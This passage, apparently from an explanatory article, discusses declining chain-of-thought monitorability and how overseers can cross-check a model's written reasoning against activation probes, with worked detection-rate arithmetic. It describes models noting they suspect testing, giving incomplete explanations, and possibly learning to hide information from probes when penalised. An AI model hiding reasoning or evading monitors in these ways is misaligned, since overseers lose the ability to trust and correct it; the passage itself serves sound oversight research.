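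Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for the May report and identified more than twenty ways current oversight could get worse. They called chain-of-thought reasoning the most informative signal available, and judged that methods for examining a model's internals weren't yet mature enough to replace it. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

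Interpretability researchers have been changing their aims. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because monitorability is declining. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes a similar move towards tasks where researchers can test whether a method helps.

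### Using each to check the other

Reading text and probing activations miss partly different problems, so an overseer can use both. Suppose reading catches 80% of serious problems and a probe catches 70% of the rest. Together they miss 6%. If the probe catches only 30% of the rest, because they are also hard to detect in activations, the two miss 14%, which is still better than the 20% missed by reading alone. False alarms also add up, so two checks that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages will together flag nearly 2%.

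Written reasoning can also provide training examples for a probe. Some models write that they think they are being tested, and researchers can use activations from those passages to train a probe to detect that suspicion, then apply it where the model hasn't mentioned a test. The probe may learn to detect writing about a test instead of the suspicion itself. Researchers can check for this by running the probe on prompts that vary in how realistic the task seems, while the model writes no reasoning.

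Researchers can also use activations to test an explanation in the text. If a model writes that it chose an answer because of a calculation, they can suppress the activations associated with a hint and ask the question again. If the answer changes, the hint probably mattered and the written explanation was incomplete. This test is too slow to run on every message, but an overseer could reserve it for important decisions and for cases where the text and a probe disagree.

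An overseer will be tempted to penalise the model whenever a probe detects something that the text leaves out. The model could then learn to write more honestly, but it could also learn to hide the information from the probe. A second probe that is not used in training would help the overseer tell which has happened.

This kind of cross-checking requires access to both the chain of thought and the activations. The developer has both, but Apollo Research points out that outside evaluators see a chain of thought only if the developer chooses to share it.
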